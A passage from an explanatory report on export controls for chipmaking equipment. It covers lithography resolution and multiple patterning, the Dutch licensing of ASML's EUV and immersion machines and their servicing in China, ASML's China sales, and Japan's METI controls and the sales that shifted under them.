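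Numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 with air between the lens and the wafer. Immersion machines raise this limit by filling the gap with water, which bends light leaving the lens less than air does. ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* gives apertures of 1.35 for the company's best DUV machines and 0.55 for its newest EUV machines, which use mirrors because glass absorbs extreme ultraviolet light. The earlier EUV machines that make most of today's advanced chips have an aperture of 0.33.

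| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Narrowest line | Smallest line spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 nm | 0.93 | 51.9 nm | 104 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 71.5 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 20.5 nm |
| EUV, newest | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 12.3 nm |

Factories do not work right at the limit. eTesters' *EUV Lithography*, a reprint of ASML's product description, gives a resolution of 13 nanometres for the 0.33 machines, which means a k1 of about 0.32 and lines 26 nanometres apart. Immersion machines in production print lines about 76 to 80 nanometres apart, so an EUV machine can print lines about three times as close together in a single exposure.

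### Several exposures instead of one

The tightest wiring on a 7-nanometre chip has a spacing of about 40 nanometres, half the smallest spacing an immersion machine can print in one exposure. Chipmakers can still make such wiring by printing the pattern in parts. In the simplest method, the machine exposes every second line, at a spacing of 80 nanometres, and an etching tool cuts those lines into a hard layer on the wafer. The factory then recoats the wafer and uses the lithography machine again to expose the missing lines, shifted by 40 nanometres. A final etch transfers both sets of lines into the chip.

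The shift has to be very accurate. If the lines and gaps are each 20 nanometres wide and the second exposure lands 2.4 nanometres to one side, the gaps alternate between 17.6 and 22.4 nanometres, an error of 12%. With a misalignment of 1.5 nanometres, the error is 7.5%. Engineers call this misalignment overlay, and both Dutch and American rules use it to separate the more advanced immersion machines from the less advanced.

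Another method depends less on alignment. The machine prints lines 80 nanometres apart, and a deposition tool covers them with a thin, even film. Etching removes the film except on the sides of each line. The factory then dissolves the original lines, leaving the two thin walls of film beside each one, 40 nanometres apart. Repeating the process on those walls reduces the spacing to 20 nanometres. But the walls form closed loops, which the factory must cut into useful pieces with further exposures, and each cut depends on accurate overlay.

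*Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*, by the ASML engineers Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es, describes how chipmaking with 193-nanometre light came to need several masks and many passes, some of which EUV eliminates. The extra passes take time, so an immersion machine that can process about 300 wafers an hour finishes only 75 an hour on a layer that needs four exposures. ASML's leading EUV model handles 230, according to the company's *Strategic report* for 2025, so replacing one EUV machine on that layer takes about three immersion machines, plus more etching and deposition tools.

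Each extra step also lowers yield, because it can spoil chips. As an illustration, if a factory adds 20 steps and each ruins 1% of the chips, about 82% of the chips that would otherwise have worked survive. Real losses vary a lot with experience. The method is still practical. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV in 2018, and SMIC makes AI processors for Huawei on immersion machines. Withholding EUV makes advanced chips slower and more expensive to produce in China, and withholding the most accurate immersion machines raises the cost further.

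### The EUV licence that lapsed

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese customer that news reports identified as SMIC. American officials spent the following year trying to stop the sale (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020, *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*). They first tried to block it under US law, but a Commerce Department audit found, according to one source, that the machine's American content fell short of the 25% de minimis threshold.

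The US government therefore had to persuade the Dutch government. Defence officials from the two countries met several times, and in June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, he received an intelligence report on what could happen if China acquired the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it within the usual eight-week review period. In January 2020 ASML was still waiting for an answer to a new application.

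If the audit was right, no American rule could apply to the machine, and the Dutch blocked it under their own law by not issuing a licence. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) instead attributes the block to American rules imposed in 2019. The two governments agreed that EUV needed a licence but disagreed for about a year on whether to grant one, and China got no machine in that time.

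China has apparently still not received an EUV machine. In June 2026 US officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, raised the possibility that one had reached the country. ASML said it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component specially designed for one, according to a statement carried by Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*. The largest machines weigh 180 tonnes and need constant attention from ASML's staff, so a secret transfer of a working one seems unlikely, though stolen parts or designs would be easier to hide.

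### The rule of September 2023

The American controls of October 2022 raised the same problem for immersion machines, because ASML could still ship its best ones from the Netherlands. In January 2023 American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding to limit such sales, but did not publish its terms.

On 8 March the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament in a letter that the government would introduce a national control list. She wrote that national security required it to bring the technology under oversight "with the greatest of speed", as quoted in IET's *Netherlands to block chip exports to China*. The rule took effect on 1 September.

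The Dutch order *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023) forbids exporting the listed equipment without a licence from the trade minister. Its legal basis is an EU provision that lets a member state, for reasons of public security or human rights, control goods that are not on the EU's common list. Because the order covers only exports from the EU, a machine can go to a factory in Ireland or Germany without a licence.

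The order uses the resolution formula with k1 set at 0.25. It covers a 193-nanometre machine if the result is 45 nanometres or less and the overlay is no worse than 1.50 nanometres. A result of 45 requires a numerical aperture of about 1.07, which no machine can reach without water, so the resolution test covers all immersion machines and no dry ones. The overlay test narrows the group to the NXT:2000i and later models. The order also covers some deposition equipment, and van Gerven noted in *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* that this affected another Dutch toolmaker, ASM.

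ASML told Chinese buyers not to expect licences for these models after 1 January 2024, but shipments continued until then, which gave Chinese chipmakers four more months to prepare (Che, 2023, *Chinese chip makers can import critical ASML tools until 2024*). Dutch and American policy differed in timing, as the Dutch rule came almost 11 months after the American controls and shipments could continue until almost 15 months after them. ASML expected Chinese customers to account for nearly half its sales in the second half of 2023 (ThePrint, 2024).

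The Dutch government ended some of ASML's permitted exports to China slightly early. On 1 January 2024, ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the government had recently withdrawn part of a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, affecting "a small number of customers in China". Dutch News' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) put the price of these machines at €80 million to €90 million each and cited a Bloomberg report that the US government had pressed for the withdrawal.

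The order allowed this because it lets the minister revoke a licence on grounds of national foreign and security policy, even if the exporter has done nothing wrong. The practical effect was small, since the remaining shipments had at most weeks to run and ASML expected no material effect on its 2023 results. But the revocation showed that Dutch licensing can change quickly without any change to the published list.

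### The months when Washington licensed the 1970i and 1980i

The 2019 audit had shown that a 25% threshold for American content was too high to block exports of an ASML machine. In October 2023 BIS set the threshold at zero for immersion machines with an overlay of more than 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, which the Dutch had left off their list. These include ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Because the machines contain American parts, ASML needed permission from Washington from mid-November to send one to an advanced factory in China. ASML said in its January statement that the restriction covered "a limited number of advanced production facilities".

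Dutch politicians resented this. Members of CDA, D66 and Volt pressed Schreinemacher in parliament to defend ASML more strongly, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch politicians angered by U.S. move to block ASML exports to China*. The American rule exempts machines that the exporting country lists itself, so the Dutch government could take back the decision by listing them.

In September 2024 Reinette Klever, Schreinemacher's successor, extended the Dutch licence requirement to machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, the same limits that BIS uses. The order, *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2024), took effect on 7 September, a day after publication. According to its explanatory note, the haste was meant to avoid significant harm to the industry. (BIS dates the change to 9 September, the following Monday.)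 In its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), ASML called this a "technical change" that would not affect its financial outlook. The company would now apply for licences to the Dutch government instead of the American one.

The list had therefore been incomplete for almost ten months, but during that time the American rule covered the factories that mattered most to Washington. The Dutch rule was then wider on paper, since it requires a licence for any buyer outside the EU, while the American rule had covered only advanced factories. The Dutch rule may be easier to satisfy in practice, because Dutch officials do not start from a presumption of denial. The ministry expected only nine applications at first and five a year after that, but those figures are a poor guide to how many machines would leave the country. One licence can cover several machines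 and customers, as the partly revoked one evidently did.

Both systems left much of the Chinese market open. In *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 report, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party objected that Chinese firms were "aggressively acquiring" DUV machines that the rules barred only particular companies from buying. A machine sold for making simple chips can also make more advanced ones, or at least some of their layers, if the owner has the other equipment and the skill. Dutch officials can attach end-use conditions to a licence, but they have to rely on inspections, ASML's engineers and the buyer to find out whether anyone breaks them.

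### Additions in 2025, and a machine outside the list

The next extension took effect on 1 April 2025, about four months after BIS had widened its own equipment controls in December 2024. Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025) said it covered "only a very limited number of technologies and goods". They are nonetheless well chosen for a factory that has to get more out of immersion machines. Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025) includes the following:

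- tools that measure overlay to within 0.5 nanometres, which a factory needs to line up repeated exposures
- systems that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on patterned wafers
- equipment that raises the output of a listed immersion machine by at least 1%
- software that calculates mask patterns for DUV machines, one way to push k1 closer to its limit
- several kinds of deposition and cleaning equipment

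The controls on output and software matter because a factory that cannot buy another machine can try to improve the ones it has. The Dutch gave 11 weeks' notice, long enough for some purchases to go ahead before the requirement took effect. As in 2023, the Dutch controls differed from the US ones mainly in coming later.

In November 2025 the newest immersion machines moved to the EU's common control list. Staatscourant's *Intrekking van de Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen* (2025) explains that the Dutch government therefore removed them from the national list, along with EUV pellicles, the thin films that protect EUV masks. Machines in the 1970i and 1980i class stayed under national control. The Dutch government can no longer drop the licence requirement for the newest machines on its own, but it still decides whether to grant each licence.

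Neither the Dutch nor the American overlay limit exceeds 2.40 nanometres. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to press the Dutch over ASML's reported plans to ship machines that the controls don't cover. The shipments would start by the end of the year, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026). The model, the NXT:1965i, is an immersion machine with the same theoretical resolution as related models, but its looser overlay puts it outside the limit.

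Moolenaar called this a loophole in Dutch controls. American controls have the same loophole, and BIS could close its part by removing the upper limit on overlay. The machine should be worse at patterns that need several closely aligned exposures, but still usable for a chip's less demanding layers, which would free more accurate machines for the difficult ones.

### Keeping sold machines running

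An immersion machine moves a wafer at high speed under a lens, with a film of water between them, and has to align each pattern to within a couple of nanometres of the last. Its laser wears out, its optics and sensors drift, and its moving parts need adjusting and replacing. Without maintenance, this alignment, called overlay, gets worse before the machine stops working, so a factory would first lose yield on the chips that need the most exposures.

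ASML therefore usually sells its machines with maintenance agreements (TrendForce, 2024). According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), Chinese factories would see yields fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's service. That estimate is plausible, but nobody has tested it across an industry. Chinese factories have their own engineers, can stock parts and could strip some machines to repair others. Each of these options has limits, though, and software or calibration data that only ASML holds would be hard to replace.

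In September 2024 the Dutch foreign ministry clarified that ASML needed a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for controlled machines it had already sold in China, including the 1970i and 1980i (AJOT, *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*, 2024). The licence is required because the orders cover specially designed parts, software and technology as well as complete machines. Repairs to a machine exported without a licence in 2021 can therefore need one today. The orders do not clearly cover an engineer's labour when it involves no controlled parts, software or know-how. American law also covers parts shipped from the United States and the work of ASML's American employees at advanced Chinese factories.

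The US has wanted stricter Dutch controls. American toolmakers have been unable to service advanced Chinese factories since October 2022, and by April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to stop ASML servicing machines sold before the Dutch controls began. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch would let some of ASML's servicing licences expire at the end of the year (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China*). No general ban followed. Bits&Chips' *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (2026) says the Dutch still allow servicing and repair in China. This difference between Dutch and American policy has lasted more than four years, longer than any other.

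Licensing repairs probably matters more for existing production than any new sales ban, because it affects every controlled machine already in use. A government that licenses repairs can also make them conditional on what the factory produces, or withdraw the licence later. Americans object that this leverage matters little if the Dutch government rarely uses it, and the ministry keeps secret how often it does.

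ASML's worldwide income from servicing and upgrades was €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales, according to the *Financial performance* section of its annual report. IO+ reports a warning from the finance chief, Roger Dassen, that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14% to 15%. On 2025 sales that would be about €4.7 billion, more than half of the servicing and upgrade income. Dassen's estimate therefore probably includes lost sales of new machines that Chinese customers would not buy without a promise of support.

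### China's share of ASML's sales

| Year | China's share | ASML's total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | €21.2 billion |
| 2023 | 29% | €27.6 billion |
| 2024 | 41% | €28.3 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | €32.7 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | About 20% | €44–45 billion |

The percentages up to 2025 are shares of sales of new machines, while ASML's forecast for 2026 refers to total sales. China accounted for 23% of machine sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* (Bakolia, 2026).

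China's share of ASML's machine sales nearly tripled in the two years when the Dutch were introducing controls. The increase came partly from a backlog of Chinese orders from 2021 and 2022, when ASML could not build machines fast enough, and partly from weak demand elsewhere and stockpiling. According to Mint's *US-China tech war*, ASML's executives told investors in January 2024 that they expected no licences for the NXT:2000i and later models, and that the curbs would reduce machine sales to China by 10% to 15%. China's share still rose to 41%, as Chinese customers bought older models in large numbers.

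ASML then forecast that China would account for about 20% of its sales in 2025, according to SemiWiki's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*, but the actual share was 33%. Its forecast for 2026 looks more reliable because most of the year has passed. Still, 20% of €44.5 billion is about €9 billion, roughly three times what ASML sold in China in 2022. China's share has fallen mainly because AI has increased sales elsewhere.

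ASML argues that further restrictions would be counterproductive. Dassen said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has made the same argument, and in 2024 he said that the restrictions were increasingly economically motivated. Zhang quotes a Chinese industry analyst who expects China's lithography machines to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030.

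The mechanism behind the argument is sound. A toolmaker improves its machines by watching them run in a factory, and a factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its output on an unproven Chinese machine. A ban removes the option of buying from ASML and gives Chinese toolmakers customers who have to put up with their machines' faults. It also costs ASML revenue that it could spend on research, though this matters less than it once did because ASML's sales grew so fast in 2026.

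But Alper and colleagues wrote in January 2020 that catching up in chipmaking was already a national priority for China, on which Beijing was spending tens of billions of dollars. ASML's argument would also have justified selling EUV machines to China in 2019, and after seven years without them China still has no commercial supplier of EUV machines of its own. This suggests that the delay can be long, but it does not show that Chinese firms will fail, because seven years is a short time in lithography. ASML is probably right that restrictions bring a Chinese rival closer, but that drawback has to be weighed against the chips that China cannot make in the meantime, and ASML has an obvious interest in emphasising the drawback.

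### Case by case, for every country, and in The Hague

Dutch ministers have said since 2023 that officials decide each licence application on its merits. The Government of the Netherlands said of the September 2024 extension that "this is not an export ban" (*The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). Case-by-case review lets the ministry approve a machine for a factory making car chips and refuse the same machine to one making AI processors. The stated aim of the 2023 order is to check in advance who will use the equipment and for what. The weakness is that a Chinese chipmaker can have several factories, or change what one of them makes.

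The second principle is that the rules are "country-neutral" (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023). But ASML told its Chinese customers months in advance that licences would stop, and no Taiwanese or American customer received a similar warning. The neutral wording still makes the measure easier to defend under trade law and gives Beijing a little less reason to treat the Netherlands as an adversary. This matters to the Dutch government, which has also clashed with China over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands.

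The third principle is that the Netherlands makes its own decisions. In 2020 the foreign ministry told Reuters that it had sovereign discretion over licences. In November 2026 its spokesperson said each state is responsible for its own security policy and export controls, according to UA.News' *Netherlands rejects US attempt to restrict ASML sales to China*. But American pressure preceded most of the important Dutch decisions, including the EUV refusal, the 2023 rule, the partial revocation of licences and the takeover of licensing for the 1970i and 1980i, so the Dutch might not have made them without it.

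The Dutch have also resisted some American demands. They have kept servicing legal through more than two years of American requests to stop it, and they chose a licensing system with more discretion than Washington wanted. In January 2025, Prime Minister Dick Schoof still said that the two countries "are aligned" on China, according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). By November 2026, with the MATCH Act threatening to take the decision away from the Dutch, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister under Schoof's successor, was telling parliament, "We will not simply be told what to do."

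## Japan: licences for chipmaking equipment and materials

Japan has faced similar American demands with much less public argument. Its main rule took effect on 23 July 2023, almost six weeks before the Dutch one. It covers many more kinds of machine because Japanese firms make equipment for far more steps of chipmaking than ASML does.

### What Japanese firms supply

A lithography machine can print a pattern only on a wafer coated with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A coater-developer spins a thin film of resist onto the wafer, bakes it, passes the wafer to the lithography machine, and then washes away the soluble part of the film. Tokyo Electron makes most coater-developers and practically all of those for EUV. Factories connect them directly to lithography machines, so a fault in either one stops both. Applied Materials, the American toolmaker with the widest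 range, sells neither coater-developers nor lithography machines, as the House Select Committee on the CCP noted.

Japanese companies such as JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu Chemical also dominate the supply of photoresist, and China still depends on them, according to the news site Domino Theory. Photoresist spoils within months, so Chinese factories could not stockpile it for long. Shin-Etsu and another Japanese company, Sumco, make about half of the world's silicon wafers. Wafers are a weaker chokepoint because Taiwanese, German and Chinese firms make them too.

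A factory also cleans each wafer many times, since a stray particle can ruin a chip. Screen Holdings and Tokyo Electron lead in machines that clean one wafer at a time. Drying is the difficult part, because the surface tension of the evaporating liquid can topple tall, narrow structures. Lasertec makes machines that inspect EUV masks, using EUV light to find flaws that other wavelengths miss. A flaw in a mask reappears on every chip printed from it.

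Japan lost its lead in lithography to ASML, which has about 83% of the market by the committee's estimate. Nikon and Canon mostly sell older kinds of machine, although Nikon also makes immersion DUV machines.

### Twenty-three items and no named country

Japan controls exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. Article 48 requires licences for certain goods, and Article 25 does the same for technology. A cabinet order lists the broad categories, and an ordinance of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) gives the technical specifications. The cabinet order already had a category for chipmaking equipment, so METI could expand the controls by amending its own ordinance, without a vote in parliament. The change raised the number of controlled types of equipment from 10 to 33 (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023, *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced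 Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*).

METI announced the plan on 31 March 2023, two months after the understanding with Washington and The Hague, and published the final text on 23 May. The rule took effect nine and a half months after the American controls, and Chinese factories used the time to stockpile equipment. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment, mostly from Japan and the Netherlands, in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites these figures, which the Financial Times calculated from customs data.

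The rule requires a licence for every destination. The minister at the time, Yasutoshi Nishimura, told reporters, "We do not have one particular country in mind with these measures." But the destination affects how hard a licence is to get. According to Hamamoto (2026), in *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained*, exporters can use bulk licences, which cover many shipments, for 42 trusted countries and territories: the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement except Russia and Japan, plus Taiwan and Singapore. China is among the roughly 160 others.

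Exporters need a licence for each sale to a country in that group. Nakagawa and colleagues describe one exception, a special bulk licence for repeated sales to the same established customer. The only stricter group contains countries such as North Korea, for which no bulk licence is available. METI does not apply a presumption of denial, but Hamamoto, who advises exporters, writes that applications to send advanced equipment to China "face a high bar". The neutral wording therefore affects how Japan justifies the rule more than how it treats Chinese buyers.

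### The Japanese and American lists

Baker McKenzie's *Japanese government imposes additional controls on semiconductor related items* (2023) gives the number of items for each production step. The last column below shows whether the US control list covered similar items for all of China when the Japanese rule took effect.

| Step | Items | What they include | On the US list in July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
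| Deposition | 11 | Tools for cobalt, tungsten and ruthenium films; mirror coatings for EUV masks | Partly, mainly metal films |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion machines; coater-developers for EUV; pellicles for EUV masks and the machines that make them | No |
| Etching | 3 | Tools that remove silicon-germanium but leave silicon; tools that cut deep, narrow holes | No |
| Cleaning | 3 | Tools that remove oxides or residues; single-wafer wet cleaners | No |
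| Annealing | 1 | Heat treatment in a vacuum | No |
| Inspection | 1 | Tools that check EUV masks | No |

Japan's list was longer than the American one because Washington relied less on lists. From October 2022, American firms needed a licence to send anything, listed or not, to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *Japan Officially Restricts Sales of Chipmaking Equipment to China* gives the thresholds as logic chips of 16 nanometres or less with non-planar transistors, flash memory of 128 layers or more, and DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Japan had no such rule for unlisted items, so it had to describe each machine. In October 2023 BIS replaced its short list with one that closely followed Japan's.

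Japan aimed its specifications at tools for making advanced chips. In the newest transistors, the gate that switches the current surrounds thin sheets of silicon. To make these sheets, a factory stacks silicon and silicon-germanium in alternating layers, then etches away the silicon-germanium. Japan controls wet etching tools that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon. It also controls the tools memory makers need to cut holes narrower than 100 nanometres and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. Many of the deposition items concern metals that replace copper in the narrowest wires, where copper's resistance rises sharply.

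Five of the 23 items matter only for EUV. China has no EUV machines, so withholding EUV coater-developers does not affect its existing factories, but it does make an EUV industry harder for China to build. Japan did not list coater-developers for immersion lithography, which China uses routinely.

Japan's controls on immersion machines were stricter than the Dutch ones. The Japanese item uses the same resolution test as the Dutch order but has no overlay condition, so Nikon has needed a licence to export any of its immersion machines since July 2023. This had little effect on Japan because Nikon sells few of them.

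### Sales and services outside the rule

Exporters could ship a machine outside the 23 items to any Chinese chipmaker, including one on the US Entity List, unless they knew of a link to weapons. Kevin Wolf, who ran US export controls under President Obama, correctly predicted this gap in Senate testimony in February 2023, before Japan or the Netherlands had published its rule. He also correctly predicted that the two countries would not restrict their citizens from helping advanced Chinese factories or control supplies for Chinese toolmakers.

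Japan's export law applies to people according to where they live. A Japanese engineer who has moved to China can therefore work for an advanced chip factory there, and the government would have to amend Article 25 of the law to stop this, according to CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023). Japan also does not screen outward investment in chips on security grounds, and investors usually only have to report it afterwards.

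The rule partly covers servicing, because exporters need a licence to provide software and technology for using a listed machine. Japanese firms can otherwise keep supplying parts and repairs to advanced Chinese factories, which their American competitors cannot do.

The law also does little to control machines once they reach a second country. METI can ask an exporter to report any resale, but it relies on the exporter's goodwill and cannot punish a breach. Firms may also be able to avoid controls by moving production abroad. In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea, Japan began requiring individual licences to export hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chipmaking chemicals there. Japanese firms moved production of the chemicals to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS (2025). This was legal because the chemicals no longer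 left Japan. Toolmakers could do the same in response to controls on China, although a factory for complex machines takes longer to move.

The House Select Committee on the CCP reported that Japan had restricted sales of some Tokyo Electron tools to particular customers, beyond the published list. CSIS found no public controls of this kind on Chinese chip firms. Both could be right if METI acts through individual notices to companies, but outsiders cannot tell how many sales any such notices have stopped.

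### Additions from 2024 to 2026

In September 2024 Japan added scanning electron microscopes and the technology for gate-all-around transistors, the silicon-sheet kind described above, to its export controls. A month later the leaders of the House committee asked Japan's ambassador for "urgent action" on equipment sales. Domino Theory inferred that they wanted Japan to restrict tools for mature chips, with features of roughly 50 to 180 nanometres, which American rules did not target.

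METI instead continued to tighten controls on advanced technology. In January 2025 it proposed controlling 21 more items, by press counts, and they came under licence on 28 May. They covered quantum computers, chips that work at extremely low temperatures, and more equipment, including mask-writing tools and nanoimprint lithography machines. Nanoimprint machines, which Canon sells as a cheaper alternative to EUV, press the pattern into the resist like a stamp. CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025) notes that the proposal also covered testing equipment, design software and materials.

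The October 2025 reform requires exporters of some unlisted goods, such as ordinary integrated circuits and inspection equipment, to check who the customer is and what the goods are for, including on sales to China. METI also expanded its End User List by 87 organisations to 835, in 15 countries and territories. The list had previously covered only concerns about weapons of mass destruction, but some organisations are now listed because of concerns about conventional weapons. Its purpose is still much narrower than that of the US Entity List, because making advanced chips is not in itself grounds for listing. Exporters can also ship to a listed organisation without a licence if the goods clearly have no weapons use.

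In February 2026 Japan extended its controls to equipment containing field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. Exporters could previously avoid the control on a chip by building it into a larger product. BIS's November 2026 rule has a similar provision for products containing AI chips. Japan's next amendment, on which public comment closed on 18 November, would make smaller changes, such as revising the definition of a controlled oscilloscope.

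None of the four rounds of export controls since 2023 that Hamamoto describes includes a rule specifically on AI chips. Japan makes few of them, and US law already covers re-exports of Nvidia processors from Japan to China. But if Washington relaxed its controls, Japan would have no AI chip policy of its own in force.

### Whose sales they were

In 2022, before the controls, Japanese companies exported about 820 billion yen of chipmaking equipment to China, 31% of their total exports of that equipment, according to Timewell. In the first three quarters of 2024, after the controls took effect, about half of Japan's equipment sales went to China. The controls covered only the most advanced tools, and Chinese factories were buying large amounts of less advanced equipment.

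American firms had a similar boom and then a similar decline.

| Company | China's share of sales, earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron | 50% (April–June 2024) | 27% (January–March 2026) |
| Applied Materials | 37% (fiscal 2024) | 30% (fiscal 2025) |
| Lam Research | 42% (fiscal 2024) | 34% (fiscal 2025) |
| KLA | 43% (fiscal 2024) | 33% (fiscal 2025) |

The Tokyo Electron figures come from Nikkei Asia, as cited by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’*. The other figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*. The shares vary considerably from quarter to quarter. Lam's fell to 26% in the quarter to June 2026 and recovered to 35% in the next, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026).

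These totals are not evidence that Japanese firms took over the market from American ones. The three American companies still earned about $19 billion in China in fiscal 2025, even though direct shipments from the United States had fallen to about $2 billion. Much of the equipment came from their plants in Singapore and Malaysia.

The evidence for backfilling is stronger for sales to Chinese companies on US government restriction lists. The House committee obtained sales data from the five largest toolmakers and counted sales to companies already restricted at the time. In 2024 Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion of equipment, compared with $786 million for Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together. The three American companies' annual sales to restricted companies had fallen by 56%, or about $1 billion, since 2022. Over the same period, Tokyo Electron and ASML's combined sales to such companies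 more than tripled.

Not all of Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion replaced American sales. Some presumably came from coater-developers, which the American firms don't make. The restricted companies were also growing, along with the rest of China's chip industry, and their share of Tokyo Electron's Chinese revenue fell from 25% in 2023 to 21% in 2024.

The American firms also found other customers. Lam's sales to companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, but its sales to all the companies that Washington had restricted by February 2025, including those not yet restricted when they bought, rose by $2 billion.

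Some Chinese buyers may also have preferred Japanese machines because they no longer trusted American suppliers. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that the unilateral US controls gave Chinese buyers reason to replace American tools. Matching Japanese rules would have removed Japanese suppliers' advantage for the tools they covered, but probably not the distrust of American suppliers.

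The claim that Japanese firms made sales the Americans lost is therefore partly true. Tokyo Electron benefited at restricted factories, but even the whole $1.23 billion is about a fifteenth of what the three American firms earned in China a year later. The sums matter less to the factories, because one missing type of machine can hold up a production line.

Chinese toolmakers have since become the main beneficiaries. In the year to March 2026, Japan's five largest equipment companies sold 1.47 trillion yen of equipment in China, down 12% from the year before and their first recorded decline. China's total equipment market barely changed in 2025, at about $49 billion. ifeng's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026) reports that domestic suppliers' share of spending on wafer-processing equipment rose from 10% in 2021 to 21% in 2025. Their share reached 37% in etching, where Tokyo Electron and Lam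 compete.

Global Times quotes an analyst who blames Japan's controls for the decline. The controls may have contributed, but they did not restrict most etching tools, and by 2015 China had set targets for replacing foreign machines. The much broader American restrictions probably did more to help Chinese toolmakers win their first customers.

### Close to Washington, and quiet about it

American pressure shaped Japan's export control system long before the dispute over chips. In 1987 US intelligence found that Toshiba Machine had supplied the Soviet Union with milling machines for submarine propellers, in breach of CoCom export rules. The outcry led Japan to strengthen its trade law and set up a centre to help exporters comply. Japan's 2022 National Security Strategy called for stronger export controls, and in February 2025 Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba and President Trump agreed to keep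 discussing how to align the two countries' controls.

Cooperating with the US on export controls also benefits Japanese companies commercially. In July 2024 the Biden administration warned allies that it might extend the foreign direct product rule to toolmakers that kept supplying China, and Tokyo Electron's shares fell by nearly 7.5%. Japan and the Netherlands objected, and the rule that followed in December exempted goods shipped from either country. Japan can lose that exemption if Washington decides that Japanese controls are too weak, so the Japanese government has a reason to tighten them periodically.

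In 2024 Toyota privately told officials that China might respond to new chip controls by cutting off minerals that carmakers need, according to Fortune (2024). Toyota is influential in Tokyo and has invested in TSMC's chip plant in Kumamoto. Despite the neutral wording of Japan's 2023 rule, China put 40 Japanese organisations on its export control and watch lists in June 2026, according to *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists* (Hsiao, 2026).

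METI also wants to keep the market power that makes Japan useful to its allies. In 2021 it set a goal of keeping Japan "strategically essential" in the contest between the United States and China. Japan becomes a little less essential each time a customer switches to a Chinese cleaning machine or photoresist, so METI has a motive to control few products and to approve some sales of those it does control.

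The MATCH Act would leave less room for this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, the bill as introduced gives the Commerce Department 150 days to negotiate equivalent controls, mainly with the Netherlands and Japan. METI and the large Japanese toolmakers have been much quieter about the bill than the Dutch government and ASML. This may be because private objections worked in 2024 and a public dispute would put the exemption at risk.

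Japanese toolmakers have a lot at stake, and Timewell warns that they would have to restructure transactions to comply. A ban on immersion machines would cost Nikon little, since it already needs licences to export them. Tokyo Electron has more to lose, because it sells the coater-developers used with immersion machines, and a Chinese factory that cannot buy another machine from ASML does not need another coater-developer.

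## South Korea: memory chips and factories in China

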